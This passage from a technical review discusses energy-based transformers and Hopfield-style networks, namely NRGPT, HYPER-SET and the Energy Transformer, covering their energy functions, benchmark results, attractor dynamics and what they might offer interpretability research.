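Hoover and colleagues also present their evidence as pictures and did not intervene on the memories shown. In one image, the model failed to draw both eyes of a white dog. They attribute this to trouble with global structure, but did not trace the mistake to particular memories or to a wrong attractor.

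### One energy per token

The Energy Transformer does not suit next-token prediction. When it completes an image, the visible tokens hardly move while the hidden ones change a lot. A GPT-style language model has no hidden tokens, and every token has to turn into the one that follows it. The joint energy is also no longer guaranteed to decrease under a causal mask.

Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *NRGPT*, solve the problem by giving each token an energy of its own:

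$$E_i = -\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_h \alpha_h \ln\sum_{j<i} e^{\beta\,\hat x_i^T A_h \hat x_j} + E_{\text{FF}}(\hat x_i), \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial E_i}{\partial \hat x_i}$$

$A_h$ is the QK matrix of head $h$, $\alpha_h$ is a learned weight, and $E_{\text{FF}}$ is the energy of the MLP. Each token's update descends only that token's own energy, so it does not depend on the energies of later tokens. The same block runs at every step.

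The step matrix $\eta$ determines how closely the model follows the gradient. Each head's OV matrix equals $\alpha_h\,\eta A_h$, so if $\eta$ is the identity, each head writes what it matches, up to scale. A learned $\eta$ gives the model more freedom, but it can make a step increase the energy. With normalisation, descent is guaranteed only if $\eta$ is a positive multiple of the diagonal matrix of the normalisation's scaling factors. Without normalisation, it is enough that the symmetric part of $\eta$ has no negative eigenvalues.

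Even then, the guarantee takes effect one token at a time. The first token has no predecessors, so its energy depends only on its own state. This energy falls but has a lower limit, so the token eventually settles. The second token's energy function is then fixed, so that token settles too, and so on through the text. Until a token's predecessors have settled, its energy can rise even while it moves downhill, because their changes keep altering its energy function. The sum over $j<i$ also leaves out the token itself, which rules out the earlier example of a token that circles forever because it attends to its own changing key.

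The proof sets no limit on how long settling takes. The paper's main language models take 6 or 12 steps on texts of up to 1,024 tokens, so the theorem gives little information about their runs.

### What the constraint costs

Dehmamy and colleagues compared NRGPT with an ordinary GPT and with a looped GPT, which also repeats one block but has no energy function. On ListOps, the models had to solve nested calculations such as SUM(2, MAX(4,13,1), MEDIAN(5,3,16)), where the answer is 0 because sums are taken modulo 20. The looped GPT needed about 23,000 parameters to learn the task, and two versions of NRGPT needed about 24,000 and 30,000. On Shakespeare's text, NRGPT's best validation losses were similar to the looped GPT's, and the larger NRGPT models overfitted less.

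OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with about 9 billion tokens, is a harder test. The table gives validation loss (lower is better) for models of the same width and for models with about the same number of parameters.

| Model | Parameters, same width | Loss | Parameters, similar size | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 124 million | 2.92 | 124 million | 2.93 |
| Looped GPT | 85 million | 3.45 | 126 million | 3.08 |
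| NRGPT | 90 million | 3.47 | 128 million | 3.30 |

At the same width, repeating one block causes nearly all of the loss in performance, and the energy adds almost nothing to it. At a similar size, the energy also clearly worsens performance, with NRGPT's perplexity about 25% higher than the looped GPT's and 45% higher than the ordinary GPT's. NRGPT did score best on MMLU, with 29.3% against 28.0% for GPT, but guessing gives 25%, and Dehmamy and colleagues advise caution about this result. NRGPT also needs up to twice as much computation per step as the looped GPT and is more sensitive to training settings.

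The most important finding for interpretability is that true gradient descent does not necessarily give the best models. Dehmamy and colleagues therefore also let the model learn $\eta$ freely, which removes the guarantee that the energy falls. Researchers who want that guarantee may have to accept a weaker model. If they study the stronger model instead, they have to measure whether its energy falls.

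### Energies that do something other than retrieve

Hu, Zou and Xu (2026) designed HYPER-SET to keep attention from merging tokens into clusters. Its attention energy has the opposite sign from the Energy Transformer's, so descending it pushes tokens apart within each head's subspace, which is nearly the reverse of retrieving a memory. A second energy pulls tokens towards learned directions and yields an MLP layer with tied weights.

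The main comparison is with a looped transformer on difficult Sudoku puzzles. With 24 iterations, HYPER-SET solved 54.7% of the boards and the looped transformer solved 49.3%, although HYPER-SET had fewer parameters. The Energy Transformer failed to learn the task. On ImageNet-1K, a large image-classification dataset, HYPER-SET scored 62.8% and a looped transformer of the same size scored 66.9%. A wider version of HYPER-SET reached 66.2%.

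Hu and colleagues argue that HYPER-SET is more interpretable because a meaningful quantity, the energy, describes its forward pass and anyone can check it. They found that the energy fell over the iterations on both Sudoku and CIFAR-10, a smaller image dataset. But a separate neural network sets the size of each step from the iteration number and the initial token. Replacing this network with a fixed step size of 0.1 reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.1% to 81.5%, and a step size of 0.5 reduced it to 25.8%. So an important part of the computation happens in a network that the energy doesn't describe.

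A third design takes its structure from Hopfield networks but gives up the energy. In Krotov and Hopfield's model with two groups of neurons, attention appears only if the memory neurons respond instantly. Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, let them respond gradually instead. Each head then keeps a running average of its attention scores from layer to layer:

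$$h_n = \alpha' h_{n-1} + (1-\alpha')\, q_n K_n^T, \qquad x_{n+1} = \alpha x_n + (1-\alpha)\,\text{softmax}(h_n)\,V_n$$

With both constants at 0.5 and no additional parameters, the perplexity of GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia text fell from 22.87 to 20.70. Perplexity fell much less with a Llama-style model, for example from 14.49 to 14.29. Tokens also stayed more distinct from each other in deep layers.

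Hopfield theory led to a successful design here, but the design probably makes individual heads harder to interpret. At $\alpha' = 0.5$, a layer's own scores make up only half of what enters its softmax. The previous layer contributes a quarter, the one before that an eighth, and so on. A researcher can no longer explain where a head attends from its own queries and keys alone. Masumura and Taki also leave the two sets of connections untied, which they acknowledge violates the assumption used to show that the energy decreases.

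### Promised and demonstrated gains

Dehmamy and colleagues list several advantages that they hope to explore in future work but have not yet tested. Researchers could study alternative answers as different minima of the energy, and use the saddle points between them to see how the model might switch from one to another. A model could stop computing once its energy levels off, but they point out that token energies can go up and down while all tokens move in parallel, so a change in energy is an unreliable signal for stopping. Developers could also add a term that raises the energy of undesirable outputs, which they imagine would resist prompt injection better than current methods do.

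The most concrete use of NRGPT's energy so far comes from research on human reading. *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty* (Dotlačil and Takmaz, 2026) compared phrases such as "the firemen that called the residents" and "the firemen that the residents called". People read "called" more slowly in the second phrase. Surprisal, which measures how improbable a word is under a model, does not predict this difference, but NRGPT's energy at the fifth of its six steps does. The energy also predicts a second difficulty, at the start of "the residents", which surprisal predicts too but attention entropy does not.

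The energy can be broken down to show where this result comes from. For a single head, with scores $s_j$ that already include $\beta$,

$$\ln\sum_j e^{s_j} = \sum_j p_j s_j - \sum_j p_j\ln p_j$$

The log-sum-exp is thus the average score under the attention weights plus the weights' entropy. At "called", the energy was 55 units higher in the harder phrase. Lower average scores added about 51 units and the MLP part added 9, while higher entropy subtracted 4. The phrase was harder mainly because the earlier words matched the query less well.

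That is a useful explanation, but it doesn't need a model with an energy, because anyone can compute the average attention score in an ordinary transformer, which Dotlačil and Takmaz suggest trying. The result also depends on the step at which one measures the energy, since the sixth step showed no significant difference for either difficulty. The study explains how people read, not why the model gives a right or wrong answer.

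An energy-based model does allow one prediction about facts that an ordinary transformer doesn't. The NRGPT version trained on OpenWebText has an MLP energy in which each neuron has two vectors, $a$ and $b$, and contributes $-(b\cdot\hat x)\,f(a\cdot\hat x)$. Its update is then

$$f(a\cdot \hat x)\,b + f'(a\cdot \hat x)\,(b\cdot \hat x)\,a$$

Suppose $a$ represents Poland and $b$ represents Warsaw. Both vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, and $f$ is GELU, a smooth version of ReLU. The neuron then writes $0.84b$ when the input is $a$, and $0.5a$ when the input is $b$. The association works in both directions, unlike in an ordinary MLP neuron.

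Editing such a neuron should therefore also change the answers to reversed questions, which edits to ordinary models tend not to do. A freely learned $\eta$ could weaken this effect, since it multiplies the neuron's entire output. Dehmamy and colleagues did not test edits. One could train NRGPT and a looped GPT on the same made-up facts, edit one fact in each, and compare how the answers to the reversed questions change.

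NRGPT repeats one block and so has only one MLP part, which means that asking which layer stores a fact no longer makes sense. Researchers would instead ask which neurons store it and at which step they act. There are fewer weights to search, but each may have different functions at different steps, and editing a weight affects every step.

### Complicated basins

An explicit energy does not guarantee that the basins are simple. Bogakovskaya, Fanaskov and Oseledets, in *Dynamics of modern Hopfield networks*, studied Hopfield networks trained as classifiers. When the activation functions had upper and lower limits, the state moved in a nearly straight line to a memory vector for its class, which is close to the textbook picture. With rectified functions such as ReLU, which have no upper limit, the dynamics were unstable, and the memory was stored in the direction of the state rather than in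 its position.

The researchers also searched for small changes to the input that would make the networks fail. Some of the Hopfield networks resisted these changes better than ordinary feed-forward classifiers, but others didn't. Even the robust ones had basins with a much more complex overall structure than a feed-forward network's class boundaries. Running such a network shows where any given state ends up, but there may be no short description of all the states that end up in the same place.

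The energy can also leave part of the state undetermined. Fanaskov and Oseledets (2025), in *Associative Memory and Dead Neurons*, analysed the general energy that Krotov and Hopfield introduced. A neuron is dead where its output stops responding to its input, as a ReLU neuron's does for negative inputs. Every state with a dead neuron lies in an unbounded region where the energy is constant, so a constant energy does not prove that the network's state has stopped changing.

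Mapping attractors takes a lot of work even in a plain Hopfield network, and a language model has far more dimensions. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) tracks how attractors and basins change as a Hopfield network learns, and presents this as a way to address the lack of transparency in AI.

### Looped models and their fixed points

In principle, researchers can test directly for attractors in models that repeat one block. They can run the block more times than usual, check whether the state stops changing, then disturb it and see whether it returns. But Hoover and colleagues point out that using the same weights at each step does not ensure that the state will settle.

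Small models provide some evidence of settling. Dehmamy and colleagues ran NRGPT on ListOps for 30 steps with $\eta$ fixed to the identity. Every token's energy fluctuated for a period, then levelled off below its starting value. A 100-step version with an unconstrained $\eta$ solved every problem, and its energies also became constant, although the theory did not guarantee this. Dehmamy and colleagues suggest that training may encourage convergence, but note that longer training might change the result. They report no test of whether tokens return after being disturbed. With an unconstrained $\eta$, constant energy does not prove that a state has settled, because the state could in principle keep circling along a contour of equal energy.

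The larger language model behaves less like a memory settling into an attractor. In the six-step NRGPT that Dotlačil and Takmaz examined, the energy flattened out at the fifth step and then changed more sharply at the sixth, whereas a state close to an attractor should move less with each step. The model may use its last step to convert what it has computed into a prediction, since the training loss was computed only from the state after that step.

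HYPER-SET's Sudoku results show that a looped model can benefit from running longer than it did in training. Running it for 48 iterations instead of 24 raised its accuracy from 54.7% to 57.2%, with most of the gain in the first few extra iterations. The looped transformer, which has no designed energy, improved from 49.3% to 51.2% and levelled off in a similar way, so steady accuracy doesn't show that a model has an energy function. Nor does it prove that the model has reached a fixed point, because the answers can stay the same while the internal state keeps changing.

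Even a confirmed fixed point would apply only to one prompt. In NRGPT, a token's energy depends on the states of all earlier tokens, so changing a word can move or remove the attractors of every token after it. An attractor that the model reaches for "The capital of Poland is" would show the state in which that computation ends, but not whether "Warsaw" came from the weights or from an earlier sentence.
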